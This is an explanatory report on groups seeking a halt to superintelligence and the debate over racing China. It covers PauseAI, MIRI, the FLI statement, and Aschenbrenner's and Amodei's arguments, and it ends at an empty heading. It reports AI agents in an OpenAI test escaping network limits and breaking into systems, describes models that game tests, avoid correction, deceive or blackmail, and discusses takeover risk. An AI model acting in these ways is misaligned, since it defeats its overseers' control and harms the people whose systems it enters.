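# AI Safety Advocates Who Expect Superintelligence Soon and Oppose Racing China

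## Who are these advocates, and what do they ask for?

Halt advocates think that artificial intelligence (AI) far more capable than any human may arrive within years, and they want governments to stop its development. They include street protesters, the staff of a small research institute in Berkeley, California, and some of the roughly 70,000 people who have signed a public call for a prohibition since October 2025. In September 2026, President Donald Trump rejected calls to slow AI down because he was concerned that regulation would make the United States lose ground to China, according to the Los Angeles Times' *AI crisis heightens the stakes of Xi's visit to Washington* (2026). Halt advocates respond that a race makes disaster more likely whichever country leads, and most want Washington and Beijing to stop together.

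Some of these advocates have long worried about superintelligence, including the American writer Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has warned of its dangers since the early 2000s. The public campaign is much more recent. In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute (FLI), a nonprofit that works on extreme risks from technology, published an open letter asking AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. The laboratories did not pause, and within months people who had taken the letter seriously were setting up their own organisations.

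### What they are afraid of

Superintelligence, or ASI, is AI that greatly outperforms all humans at essentially all cognitive tasks. Nobody has built it. Forecasters usually expect artificial general intelligence (AGI) first, meaning AI that matches humans across those tasks. The gap between the two could be short if AI systems do the research that produces more capable ones, a process called recursive self-improvement. The Los Angeles Times reported that Anthropic and OpenAI were beginning to use their most advanced models to train the next ones. Connor Leahy, who runs the campaign group ControlAI's US work, told the newspaper that recursive self-improvement is "the most likely candidate for the point of no return".

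The fear rests on the technical problem of alignment, which means making an AI system reliably pursue the goals its makers intend. Alignment is hard because engineers train modern models instead of writing their behaviour line by line. In training, a computer repeatedly adjusts a vast set of numbers until the model's answers score well. This produces a system that does well on the cases the engineers tried, but it doesn't show them what goals the system has, and nobody can yet work those out from the numbers. A model may behave well in a test because it has the goals its makers wanted or because training rewarded good behaviour in tests, and these two cases can look the same from the outside.

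While an AI system is weaker than its supervisors, a mistake of this kind is a minor problem, because someone notices it and engineers retrain the system. Halt advocates worry about a system that can foresee this correction and avoid it. Loss of control means that AI systems pursue goals their makers did not intend and nobody can stop them. This could happen without malice, because almost any goal is easier to reach with more computers, more money and no one able to switch the system off.

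A small version of the problem has already occurred. Yeni Şafak's *London protesters demand pause on advanced AI* reports that in July 2026, during an internal test, OpenAI's agents (AI systems that carry out tasks by themselves) got around network restrictions, communicated through unauthorised channels and broke into parts of OpenAI's and Hugging Face's systems. The agents fell far short of superintelligence, and OpenAI moved to contain them. The episode supports the claim that present training does not guarantee obedience, but it is weaker evidence that a more capable system would kill everyone.

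Researchers disagree widely on that larger claim. PauseAI's *FAQ* reports that AI safety researchers put the probability of a very bad outcome, such as human extinction, at anywhere from 2% to 97%, with an average of 30%. For AI researchers in general, it gives a mean of about 14% and a median of 5%. PauseAI concedes that both groups have reasons to lean one way, since people who work on safety tend to think safety matters and people who build AI tend to think AI is a good thing. It then compares humanity to passengers on a plane whose engineers put the chance of a crash at 14%. The median would be a fairer figure, because half of the researchers surveyed put the risk at 5% or lower, though few people would board a plane with a 5% chance of crashing.

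### PauseAI and PauseAI US

Joep Meindertsma, a Dutch entrepreneur, put his job on hold and founded PauseAI in Utrecht in May 2023. Transformer's *A brief guide to the groups protesting over AI* traces the idea to the FLI letter of two months before. The group's first public action, according to PauseAI's *About Us*, was a protest outside Microsoft's lobbying office in Brussels. Its volunteers then protested outside the first AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park in November 2023, and in thirteen countries in May 2024, before the next summit in Seoul. PauseAI now has national chapters in countries including Sweden, Nigeria and Australia.

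PauseAI (2024) asked for a worldwide halt to the training of general AI systems more powerful than GPT-4 until developers can guarantee that such systems are safe and the public has democratic control of them. Under its definition, a system is more powerful if it has more than a trillion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), is trained with more than 10^25 FLOP (arithmetic operations by a computer), or is likely to exceed GPT-4's capabilities. Narrow systems, such as software that spots cancer in scans, would stay legal, as would most AI that people use now. An agency modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency would approve large training runs. The pause has no end date. PauseAI accepts that alignment may prove impossible, and says that in that case nobody should ever train such systems.

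PauseAI US shares PauseAI's name and cause but is a separate organisation with its own leadership. Holly Elmore, a former animal welfare activist, founded it. In *Holly Elmore*, a short Future of Life Institute profile, she explains that after the 2023 letter she saw an approach that nobody was trying. The organisation registered in California on 24 January 2024, according to PauseAI's legal details page. In an appeal for local organisers, PauseAI US asked for a global treaty to prevent smarter-than-human AI until people know how to make it safe, and for federal and state safeguards in the meantime.

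These advocates mainly lobby, but they also hold some protests. According to De Simone's *A future worth fighting for*, close to 100 people rallied at the Capitol on 13 April 2026, while dozens of citizens from 18 states met their representatives in Congress to argue for a treaty. In February, PauseAI's European volunteers had demonstrated outside the European Parliament to ask the EU to open treaty talks.

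The crowds at these protests are small, and not everyone in them wants a halt to AI development. Transformer's *Scream if you want to move slower!* reported that the London march of February 2026 peaked at about 300 people, compared with a few dozen at a PauseAI protest the summer before. PauseAI organised the march with Pull the Plug, a new group that wants citizens' assemblies to decide how AI develops. Some marchers cared more about frivolous uses of AI, or its effect on people's thinking, than about extinction. Hundreds marched in London again in November 2026. One marcher, 60-year-old Alastair, told reporters that "nobody will win this race".

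Two other groups are easy to confuse with PauseAI. Members of Stop AI, founded in 2024, block office doors and accept arrest. PauseAI says the founders of Stop AI set it up because PauseAI's leaders would not let them break the law. Stop The AI Race, Michaël Trazzi's campaign, deals most directly with China. According to enikos.gr's *Stop The AI Race*, about 150 people gathered outside OpenAI's headquarters in San Francisco in November 2026, days before Trump was to meet Chinese president Xi Jinping. They asked the two leaders to negotiate a treaty against superintelligence. A former software engineer in the crowd explained that if only Anthropic slows down, OpenAI takes the lead, and if only the United States slows down, China does.

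### The Machine Intelligence Research Institute

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) supplied much of the theory behind these protests. Yudkowsky co-founded it, and Nate Soares is its president. In September 2025 the two published the bestseller *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, whose title now appears on protesters' placards. Yudkowsky and Soares mean the title literally. *New Statement Calls For Not Building Superintelligence*, a sympathetic commentary, explains that "it" is superintelligence and "everyone dies" means that probably everyone on the planet would die.

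MIRI's institutional wording is a little more careful. MIRI's *Summary* of its treaty proposal calls catastrophe "the most likely outcome" if anyone, anywhere builds superhuman AI "using present methods". The institute does not rule out that people could one day build a superintelligence safely with methods nobody has yet, and one purpose of the halt it wants is to give researchers time to look for them. The word "anyone" is just as important to the argument about China, because if the builder's nationality makes no difference to the outcome, getting there first is worth nothing.

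MIRI also works on how a halt could operate. In November 2025, its Technical Governance Team published a draft agreement (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) for a coalition, led by the United States and China, that would limit the scale of AI training and restrict dangerous research. The team treats the race as a coordination problem in which no state gains from a rogue AI, but none wants to fall behind its rivals. Its proposed training limit is lower than PauseAI's, which is already low by industry standards. MIRI cites an estimate that developers had trained about 30 models with more than 10^25 FLOP by 2025.

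### The Statement on Superintelligence

The Future of Life Institute's *Statement on Superintelligence*, released on 22 October 2025, makes one demand, "a prohibition on the development of superintelligence". The prohibition would stay in place until scientists broadly agree that developers will build superintelligence safely and keep it under control, and until the public strongly supports the project. The Center for AI Safety's May 2023 statement, which people from OpenAI, Google and Microsoft signed, named extinction as a risk but did not ask for any particular measure.

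The signature count grew fast and then nearly levelled off. The Nation (Thailand)'s *Over 800 global tech leaders urge halt to development of superintelligent AI* (2025) reported more than 800 names on the day of release. That evening the Future of Life Institute (FLI) claimed over 15,000, and its October newsletter, *Over 65,000 Sign to Ban the Development of Superintelligence*, put the total at almost 65,000. By 26 July 2026, nine months later, the total had risen by some 6,000 to 71,390, including 5,000 from a parallel petition by the campaign group Ekō.

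The signers come from a wide range of professions and political camps. They include Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the founders of modern AI, and Andrew Yao, a Turing Award winner who teaches at Tsinghua University in Beijing. Steve Bannon, once Trump's chief strategist, signed, as did Susan Rice, Barack Obama's national security adviser, and Admiral Mike Mullen, a former chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff. The list also has evangelical leaders, an adviser to the Pope, seven former members of Congress, and researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #65* called it the broadest group ever to sign an open letter about AI safety.

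Such breadth was possible because the Statement leaves so much open. It does not specify who would impose the prohibition, how anyone would measure a consensus, or what a country should do if another one refuses. The signers do not even agree on whether they have asked for a ban. FLI's newsletter used that word in its headline, but Stuart Russell, a Berkeley computer scientist who signed, wrote that the proposal is "not a ban or even a moratorium in the usual sense" but a requirement for adequate safety measures. His remark appears in the launch announcement, *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* (Hardin, 2026), which defines superintelligence more loosely than the Statement does. A machine would meet the announcement's definition sooner, because it would have to outperform all humans at only "most" cognitive tasks, whereas the Statement's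 preamble says "essentially all."

The Statement does not mention China or include any signer's forecast. Its closest reference to racing is a line in the preamble about the growing number of people who "oppose a rush to superintelligence", and its closest reference to a date is a remark that many companies aim to build it "in the coming decade". A signature therefore doesn't prove that someone has short timelines (the expectation that AGI or superintelligence is likely within a few years, or at most about a decade) or opposes racing China. Someone who thinks superintelligence is forty years away could sign in good conscience, as could someone who wants the United States to stay well ahead of China in every kind of AI short of superintelligence.

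FLI itself has blurred this point. Its president, Max Tegmark, said at the launch that "95% of Americans don't want a race to superintelligence". But the poll that FLI published alongside the Statement found that 5% supported the present state of unregulated development. People who want more regulation need not oppose a race, and some may want the United States to win it under better rules. The relevant figure is the 64% who thought that nobody should develop superintelligence until scientists agree that it is safe and controllable.

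### ControlAI and the AI Futures Project

ControlAI began in 2023 as an offshoot of Leahy's AI company, Conjecture. It advertises and talks to legislators rather than holding demonstrations. Transformer considered its most notable achievement to be a statement on AI's extinction risk signed by British MPs and members of the House of Lords. In the United States, ControlAI wants a law prohibiting the development of superintelligence, and it advised Senator Bernie Sanders on his Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act. It claims more than 100 briefings for members of Congress and their staff and over 195,000 messages from constituents. Because the group helped people send those messages, their number reflects its campaigning more than public opinion.

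These groups overlap. FLI, ControlAI and PauseAI all endorsed *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026), alongside trade unions and Christian organisations that have no record of worrying about superintelligence.

The AI Futures Project is a small group of forecasters led by Daniel Kokotajlo, who used to work at OpenAI. Its influence comes from *AI 2027*, an April 2025 scenario that describes, almost month by month, how superintelligence arrives at the end of 2027, with an American company only months ahead of a Chinese one. In one of its two endings, the Americans keep racing because their lead is so small, and the AI eventually kills everyone. In the other, they slow down and keep control. The group presented 2027 as a plausible date, not a settled one, and has since revised its forecasts.

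### How soon?

Leading halt advocates are often vaguer about dates than their reputation suggests. PauseAI says that superintelligence might take months or decades and that nobody knows which. Because forecasters have been badly wrong before, it asks people to act as if very little time is left. It says that, not long ago, people expected AI to pass the SAT, the American college entrance test, in 2055, and AI passed it in 2023. Someone who expects superintelligence to take decades could also accept this argument for precaution. Individual protesters go further. Chris, a 33-year-old on the London march of November 2026, said that many experts warn of superintelligence within as little as one or two years.

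Yudkowsky and Soares are confident about the outcome of superintelligence but decline to name the year it will arrive, and MIRI's *Summary* gives no date either. They argue that a ban is urgent because it has to come before superintelligence does, whenever that is.

The signers' forecasts have to be drawn from what they have said outside the Statement. Bengio said at the launch that frontier systems "could surpass most individuals across most cognitive tasks within just a few years", which is nearer to AGI than to superintelligence. Hinton, who puts the chance that AI wipes out humanity at 10 to 20%, has warned that Congress has "maybe a year" left to act, according to Common Dreams' *Urgent Calls to Halt AI Race Grow*, though the technology itself could take longer. FLI says that leading experts believe superintelligence is less than ten years away, a claim that fits Bengio and Hinton better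 than the seventy thousand signers as a whole.

The campaign groups are clearer about China. PauseAI says it is "primarily asking for an international pause, enforced by a treaty", and that China would have to sign. Its 2024 proposal also urged individual countries, above all the United States, to start pausing immediately, which is in tension with its call for a treaty. In *Every Debate On Pausing AI* (Astral Codex Ten, March 2026), Scott Alexander complained that opponents keep attacking a one-country pause that "almost nobody wants". In *DC March for an AI Treaty*, PauseAI DC's volunteers blamed both governments equally for focusing so much on coming first that they fail to make sure AI is safe.

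| Group | Demand | Timeline | Stated position on China |
|---|---|---|---|
| PauseAI | No training of general AI beyond GPT-4's level until it is safe and under democratic control | Months or decades; act as if time is short | China must sign the treaty, but single countries should start now |
| PauseAI US | Global treaty against smarter-than-human AI until it is safe; federal and state safeguards | No year in its demand | Its Washington volunteers see both countries in a "race to the bottom" that a treaty could end |
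| MIRI | International agreement that halts work towards superintelligence | No year in its treaty summary; catastrophe likely whenever anyone builds it by present methods | The United States and China should lead the agreement together |
| Statement on Superintelligence | Prohibition until there is scientific consensus on safety and strong public buy-in | Companies' goal of "the coming decade"; no forecast by signers | None |
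| ControlAI | Law that prohibits superintelligence | No year in its demand; recursive self-improvement is the likely point of no return | Calls superintelligence a global and national security risk; its American demand concerns domestic law |
| AI Futures Project | Publishes forecasts and scenarios | End of 2027 in its 2025 scenario; revised since | In its scenario, racing China on a thin lead ends in extinction |

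## Why do people who expect powerful AI equally soon disagree about racing?

Some of the people who expect superintelligence soonest think the United States has to build it before China does. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, and Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, both argued this in 2024, when their timelines were about as short as the one in *AI 2027*. People who work on AI safety also disagree about racing. Tegmark says one camp wants to "race to superintelligence safely" because it believes somebody will inevitably build it and its own side should be first.

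### Aschenbrenner's case for an American lead

Aschenbrenner belonged to OpenAI's Superalignment team, which looked for ways to control AI systems smarter than people. According to a reading list from Aalborg University, OpenAI fired him in April 2024 after he raised security concerns. That June he published *Situational Awareness*, a long series of essays. His argument about China, most of it from the essay *The Free World Must Prevail*, goes as follows:

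1. AGI is likely around 2027, and AI systems that do AI research will soon turn it into superintelligence.
2. Superintelligence gives its owner a decisive military advantage, and a lead of mere months could be enough.
3. China can compete, because it builds power stations faster than America does and can steal American algorithms.
4. A dictator with superintelligence could conquer other countries and make his rule at home permanent.
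5. Controlling systems much smarter than people is an unsolved but solvable problem, and only a country with a comfortable lead can take the time to solve it.
6. No treaty would hold while the race is close, because cheating would pay too well.
7. The United States must therefore lead, and use its lead to enforce safety rules on everyone else.

As *Summary of Situational Awareness* condenses the timeline, vastly superhuman AI follows about a year after AGI.

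Aschenbrenner supports the military claim with the Gulf War. Iraq had the world's fourth-largest army, yet an American-led coalition whose technology was 20 to 30 years ahead destroyed it in a 100-hour ground war. The coalition lost 292 people and 31 tanks, while Iraq lost more than 3,000 tanks and at least 20,000 people. Aschenbrenner thinks that billions of automated researchers could make a century of military progress in less than a decade, so a lead of one to three years in superintelligence might give as large an advantage as the coalition had. He thinks such a lead could defeat even nuclear weapons, for instance if better sensors found the submarines that carry them.

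The comparison depends on how fast new designs become working weapons, and Aschenbrenner concedes that "many frictions" could slow this down. Better technology also decides total wars more reliably than limited ones. The Taliban returned to power in 2021 despite the United States' enormous technological advantage.

Aschenbrenner calls the hope of a safety treaty "fanciful". In the 1980s the United States and the Soviet Union could agree to cut their arsenals because each kept thousands of warheads, so a cheat who built a few more gained little. He thinks an agreement to stop short of superintelligence would be more like a promise to own no nuclear weapons at all, because whoever secretly broke it first could dominate everyone else. He wants a deal with Beijing only once America has clearly won. China would then accept limits on AI in return for a share of its benefits and a guarantee that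 nobody would interfere in its affairs. He admits that the period before such a deal would be dangerous, because a country about to lose has a strong reason to attack its rival's data centres while it still can.

Aschenbrenner has since founded Situational Awareness LP, an AI investment fund that manages more than $1.5 billion, according to Aalborg University. The fund suggests that he still expects rapid progress, but it doesn't show whether he still thinks a treaty is fanciful.

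### Amodei's entente

Amodei reached a similar policy from his fear of AI in the hands of autocrats. Amodei, in *Machines of Loving Grace*, an October 2024 essay mostly about the benefits of AI, proposed an "entente strategy" for a coalition of democracies. He writes of "powerful AI", by which he means a system smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most fields that can work by itself for weeks and run as millions of copies. It would be at least AGI, and in some respects already beyond it. His argument has these steps:

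1. Powerful AI could arrive within a few years.
2. AI doesn't favour democracy by its nature, and it improves the propaganda and surveillance on which autocrats rely.
3. Democracies therefore need the upper hand when powerful AI arrives.
4. They can gain a clear lead, even if only a temporary one, by scaling up quickly and denying their adversaries chips and the machines that make chips.
5. They can use the lead to become militarily superior, and offer the benefits of AI to countries that support them.
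6. As more countries join, the remaining adversaries will find it better to stop competing and take the same offer.

If these steps all work, Amodei hopes for an "eternal 1991", in which democracies keep the dominance they had at the end of the Cold War. None of them concerns whether the coalition can control its own AI. He begins this part of the essay by supposing that AI has already reduced disease, poverty and inequality, which it could hardly do if its makers had lost control of it.

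In *The Adolescence of Technology* (January 2026), Amodei wrote that the point at which one generation of AI builds the next by itself might be only one or two years away. AI was already doing 90% of the programming for Anthropic's products, according to Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026). Amodei accepted that loss of control was a real danger, but he called the idea of stopping or even substantially slowing AI "fundamentally untenable". He argued that if every company in the democracies stopped, authoritarian countries would carry on, and nobody has a way to make them stop. He wants chip controls to hold those countries back for a few years, so that democracies have a "buffer" that they can "spend" on building AI more carefully.

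The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *On The Adolescence of Technology*, judged Amodei's essay "entirely consistent with his previous statements", and it was consistent on China. Four months later, Anthropic's *2028* (2026) specified the lead over China that the company wanted, 12 to 24 months by 2028. Amodei has changed his position more on the speed of AI development. In September 2026 he called for AI companies to coordinate the pace of progress, eight months after dismissing a substantial slowdown.

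### The premises that divide them

| Premise | Aschenbrenner and Amodei | Halt advocates |
|---|---|---|
| The winner can control what it builds | Aschenbrenner: unsolved but solvable. Amodei: a real risk, with good odds of overcoming it | MIRI: catastrophe is the most likely outcome by present methods |
| A short lead gives lasting power | Aschenbrenner: even months could be decisive. Amodei: a temporary lead might become a durable one | The power would belong to the AI system, whichever country built it |
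| A country can spend its lead on safety | Yes, if the lead is long enough | A leader with rivals close behind will keep racing, as in one ending of *AI 2027* |
| A Chinese victory would be a disaster | Yes: a dictatorship that nobody could overthrow | No worse than an American victory if neither country can control its AI |
| Washington and Beijing can agree to stop | Aschenbrenner: a deal is realistic only after America has clearly won. Amodei: nobody could enforce a stop | Yes, because a rogue AI threatens both governments |

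Amodei has given a detailed answer to pessimists about control, who expect a capable AI system to seek power because power helps with almost any goal. He thinks they treat a plausible story as proof. Anthropic's researchers have found that models don't pursue one narrow goal, and seem to pick up a range of humanlike characters from the text they learn from. He still takes the danger seriously, since AI models have deceived, blackmailed and cheated. His reply works well against people who say disaster is certain, but it is weaker against those who say it is likely. He thinks humanity's odds are good if it acts decisively and carefully, but he doesn't put a number on them.

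Aschenbrenner also cites the nuclear non-proliferation regime as a precedent, and Amodei cites Atoms for Peace, the American programme that shared civilian nuclear technology. AI Frontiers' *Why Racing to Artificial Superintelligence Would Undermine America's National Security* argues that the comparison with nuclear weapons leaves out the problem of control, because nuclear weapons need human operators and a superintelligence would act on its own.

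The two sides disagree less than one might expect about how much power superintelligence could bring. The philosopher Nick Bostrom coined the term "decisive strategic advantage" for a lead big enough to achieve complete world domination. *Counter-considerations on AI arms races* points out that advocates of racing usually avoid the phrase. Amodei prefers "robust military superiority". Most halt advocates agree that superintelligence could bring this much power, which is why they fear it. Someone who doubts it has a different reason not to race, since coming second would matter less.

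A lead makes AI safer only if the leader gives up some of it. Aschenbrenner imagines the leader delaying for six months during the fastest stretch of recursive self-improvement, or switching a large share of its computers to alignment research. He thinks a two-year lead would allow this and a two-month lead would leave no margin. In May 2026 Anthropic estimated that American systems were "at least several months" ahead of Chinese ones, and warned that a neck-and-neck race would push companies to release models without prudent safety measures. Racing while leaving time for safety therefore requires a longer lead than America seemed to have that spring. Anthropic thinks tighter chip controls could provide it.

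Even a long lead can be used for either safety work or military advantage. A government that believes a few months' lead brings decisive military power will be reluctant to use those months for safety. A lead over China also doesn't give an American company a lead over its domestic competitors. Amodei would put companies in democracies under common legal rules, but he admits that American policymakers have largely rejected even modest ones.

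Both men fear that a Chinese victory would bring tyranny that never ends. Past dictators needed soldiers and police, who sometimes refused to obey, but robots would not refuse. Amodei worries most about the Chinese Communist Party, but he also lists democratic governments and AI companies among those who might abuse powerful AI. Halt advocates can accept all of this, but they point out that it assumes a dictator can control his AI.

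The prospects for an agreement also depend partly on whether governments think they could control superintelligence. Two governments that see it as a weapon have good reason to race for it. If both came to believe that its builder would lose control of it, neither would expect to gain by cheating, and a treaty would be much easier to keep. If only one believed this, the other would still be tempted to cheat. *Against Aschenbrenner* argues that talk of national survival makes the dangerous world Aschenbrenner describes more likely.

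A calculation with invented numbers shows how much depends on each premise. Suppose two people expect superintelligence in 2028. They give 100 points to a future that democracies shape, 20 to a world under a Chinese dictatorship and 0 to human extinction. They think America would have an 80% chance of winning a race, and that any winner would have a 50% chance of keeping control of its AI. The race is then worth 0.5 × (0.8 × 100 + 0.2 × 20) = 42 points.

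The alternative is to seek a mutual halt, which has a 50% chance of holding. A halt that holds is worth 80 points, because the benefits of AI come later. If the halt fails, China breaks it and wins the race, with the same 50% chance of control. Seeking a halt is worth 0.5 × 80 + 0.5 × 0.5 × 20 = 45 points, slightly more than racing. Each row of the table changes one belief and keeps the date the same.

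| What changes | Racing | Seeking a halt |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 42 | 45 |
| Any winner has a 90% chance of keeping control | 76 | 49 |
| America spends its lead on safety and raises its own chance of control to 70% | 58 | 45 |
| A Chinese dictatorship is worse than extinction, at −50 points | 35 | 28 |
| A halt has only a 30% chance of holding | 42 | 31 |
| A lead gives no lasting power, so a Chinese victory is worth 60 points | 46 | 55 |

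Four of the five changes turn an advocate of a halt into an advocate of racing, even though the expected date of powerful AI stays the same. The starting numbers are deliberately close together. Someone who gives the winner only a 5% chance of keeping control, which is closer to MIRI's view, would score racing at about 4 points and seeking a halt at about 40. For that person, no plausible opinion about the Chinese government changes the answer, and even a treaty with a one in twenty chance of holding is worth trying. The argument about China therefore matters most to people who think the winner could plausibly either keep or lose control.

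### What halt advocates would still compete for

People can oppose a race to superintelligence and still want America to compete with China. In June 2025 Mark Beall, a former Pentagon AI official, told the House select committee on the Chinese Communist Party that America and China are in two races. One is for commercial, military and geopolitical advantage, and Beall wanted America to dominate it. He recommended deregulation, faster adoption by the armed forces, exports of American AI to allies, and better protection against Chinese military researchers who buy or steal American technology.

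The other race is towards superintelligence, and Beall said that it "cannot be won – only survived". He compared it to the Cuban missile crisis, after which the superpowers stepped back. For this race he recommended a narrow dialogue with Beijing, which might lead to a deal if the two sides could find adequate ways to verify it. Beall is more hawkish than most people who want a halt. He asked Congress to be open to a treaty, which is much less than a prohibition, and he wanted to accelerate in the first race, which PauseAI could not accept.

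The two races are also hard to separate. Companies sell the same general models to offices, armies and AI researchers, and the revenue helps pay for the next, more capable model. A government that speeds up the commercial race will probably speed up the other, unless it sets a limit that developers may not exceed.

Max Tegmark and his colleague Anthony Aguirre, the Future of Life Institute's executive director, would draw the line by the kind of system. In *The AGI Entente Delusion*, Tegmark calls Amodei's strategy "fundamentally flawed and against US national security interests". He would rather see countries compete on tool AI, meaning controllable systems that serve particular purposes. Aguirre's test in *Keep the Future Human* (2025) is whether a system combines high intelligence, generality and autonomy. Software that predicts protein shapes is extremely capable in one field, but it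 isn't general and doesn't act by itself. Aguirre is content for people to build strong systems with one or two of these qualities, but wants them to stop before combining all three.

That line was easier to see when most AI products were chatbots. Agents now write software and run computers for hours at a time, so they already combine the three qualities to some degree, and a regulator would have to decide what degree to allow. Amodei's objection is more basic. He thinks only comparably powerful AI can defend a country against powerful AI. If he is right, tools are enough only while nobody builds anything stronger, so competing on tools would depend on a lasting mutual halt on stronger AI.

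Such a halt would also favour China in one respect. In *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China*, on Astral Codex Ten, Scott Alexander, who helped to write *AI 2027*, divides the contest into chips, models and applications. He thinks that America is far ahead in chips, and therefore in models, while China is likelier to dominate in applications such as factories and robots. An agreement that stopped both countries from training better models would restrict competition where America is strongest but not where China is. Halt advocates who believe that the next models could kill everyone will consider this a minor drawback, but it helps to explain why a hawk would suspect that the agreement is a bad deal for America.

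### Why many of them support chip controls

Many AI safety advocates join China hawks in supporting American limits on chip sales to China. Scott Alexander explains why on his blog, Astral Codex Ten. He argues that a model's quality depends mainly on the computing power used to train it. In 2025 he estimated that America had about ten times as much computing power as China, which he thought gave it a lead of one to two years. He cites projections by the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, that in 2026 America would add 31 times as much computing power as China if nobody smuggled chips, and 10 times as much if smuggling continued at its usual rate. If Washington allowed direct sales of advanced chips, the ratio would fall to about two.

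Chip controls could also make a halt easier to verify. Safety advocates want chips to carry tags that let governments track their location and use. The tags would make smuggling harder now, and Alexander thinks they would be a key technology for monitoring an international pause later.

Alexander, speaking for safety advocates in general, writes that "we actually want to win the race with China", but PauseAI does not want that. People who want a halt can support the same chip controls for a different reason. Amodei hopes the controls will let democracies build AI more carefully and still "comfortably beat the autocracies". Halt advocates could use the extra time to negotiate, and if the talks succeeded, inspectors would have fewer Chinese chips to find.

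Short timelines strengthen the case for export controls on chips. According to the International Center for Law and Economics (ICLE), that case rests on the prediction that AI will transform the world within two or three years. If it takes much longer, China may have a strong chip industry of its own, and the controls could backfire. Alexander expects China to need until the 2030s to build one. Anthropic, which lobbies for tighter controls, cites an analysis of company plans in which Huawei produces 4% as much computing power as Nvidia in 2026 and 2% in 2027. But Anthropic also cites a *Financial Times* report that Alibaba and ByteDance get around the controls by training their best models on restricted American chips in South-East Asian data centres, which American export law doesn't cover.

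Opponents of racing mainly object that chip controls intensify the race. One argument is that scarcity pushes China to make its own chips and use them more efficiently. Alexander replies that Beijing wants to make its own chips whatever Washington does, and that Chinese models have so far been no more efficient than American ones. Another argument is that a growing American lead could frighten Beijing into making chip independence its top national priority, up from perhaps fifth now.

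Alexander replies that people who want to keep America's lead small to avoid scaring China can't consistently complain that safety rules would shrink it. This is a fair point against accelerationists who want to sell chips and avoid regulation, but it doesn't answer a halt advocate who would accept both a smaller lead and stricter rules, and who worries that chip controls will make Beijing less willing to negotiate. Chinese officials can't easily tell whether Washington is holding back chips to gain time for talks or to win the race. Washington could make its purpose clearer by offering to relax the controls as part of an agreement or to put its own chips under the same tracking.

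## How would racing make disaster more likely?

Superintelligence could be dangerous even if only one careful laboratory were trying to build it. Halt advocates claim that a race between the United States and China would add to the danger. A race leaves less time for safety work, and each side gains from the other's progress through copying and theft. The country that is behind may be tempted to attack, and the winner's lead may last only a few months.

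Max Tegmark's *The Hopium Wars: The AGI Entente Delusion* (2024) argues that the race to AGI is a "suicide race", in which both sides lose massively if either crosses the finish line, because engineers are closer to building AGI than to controlling it. In an arms race, by contrast, the winner ends up better off than the loser. Aschenbrenner and Amodei accept that machines smarter than people could take over, but they expect to keep control, so they would reject that label. *Counter-considerations on AI arms races* makes the weaker claim that a race can leave both countries worse off than before, even if one gains power over the other. This claim doesn't require disaster to be certain.

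### Less time for safety work

Tegmark thinks that if the West races, China is virtually certain to race too, and both will cut corners on safety. Safety research and work on more capable models compete for the same people and computers. A lab that stops to find out why its model gave deceptive answers in a test loses weeks that a rival can use to train a larger model.

In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) accept for the sake of argument the two main assumptions in the case for racing: that superintelligence would give its first owner a decisive military advantage, and that governments are rational and know this. They point out that one country could gain such an advantage only if AI improved in a sudden leap, because rivals could keep up with gradual progress or intervene in time. But AI is hardest to control during a sudden leap, because methods that worked on one generation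 might fail on a far more capable one, and engineers would have little time to invent new ones. Losing control would also be most dangerous with an AI that could defeat every army.

Katzke and Futerman take no position on how likely loss of control is. They argue only that people who expect superintelligence to bring a decisive military advantage should also expect a higher risk of losing control of it. The argument doesn't apply to someone who wants America ahead for ordinary commercial or military reasons.

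Racing countries could still share what they learn about safety. Tegmark argues that a company with a real plan for controlling AGI has every reason to publish it, because if it loses the race, it will be better off if the winner's AI is under control. He concludes that companies claiming to have a secret plan are lying. That goes too far, since a method that makes AI easier to control can also make it a better product, which gives a company a commercial reason to keep the method secret.

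### Copying and theft

A country that races ahead can also help its rival, which may steal what it builds. The most valuable part of an AI system is its weights, the numbers that training produces, and a thief who copies them gets the result of that training for almost nothing. Katzke and Futerman doubt that any project could keep its weights safe from a determined government, since spies can bribe or blackmail staff, and some staff may leak out of conviction. Key information reached the Soviet Union even from the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs in wartime secrecy.

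Rivals can sometimes catch up without stealing. OpenAI has claimed that the Chinese company DeepSeek made its model by distillation, or training a new model on the answers of an existing one. According to Lawfare, OpenAI did not publish its evidence. The first AGI would also show everyone else that AGI is possible, and roughly how to build it.

If China can easily copy American work, American spending speeds up both countries, and the lead that was supposed to allow time for safety work shrinks. Hawks can reply that this is a reason for better security, but Katzke and Futerman expect that isolated computers and constant surveillance would put off some of the best researchers. Moving the whole project to a few guarded sites would also make it easier to destroy in a single attack.

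### The temptation to strike first

Nuclear powers deter each other because each could still retaliate after an attack. Katzke and Futerman argue that a superintelligence able to find and disable a country's nuclear weapons would end that protection. If China believed America was about to build one, it would have reason to stop the project while it still could. It might use cyberattacks or conventional weapons against data centres and chip factories, hoping the war would stay limited. Katzke and Futerman cite a war game about a race to powerful AI in which countries that were behind regularly ended up in direct military conflict.

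They see three ways for America to race without a serious risk of this kind of war, and find none of them convincing:

- China might not realise how important superintelligence is. But then China would not be racing, and America would have no need to.
- America might hide its progress. That would be hard, because data centres on this scale use huge amounts of electricity and chips.
- China might think it could win. But then the race would be so close that America would have no spare time for safety.

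Good security therefore makes an attack more likely, because a rival that can steal the technology has less need to bomb it.

The argument shows that a strike could be rational, but it is weaker evidence that one would happen. Any attack on American soil would risk nuclear retaliation, so a government would have to be very sure that superintelligence was both close and decisive before it attacked. America also held back in a similar case, when the mathematician John von Neumann wanted it to bomb Moscow before the Soviet Union caught up in nuclear weapons.

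### What does the winner do next?

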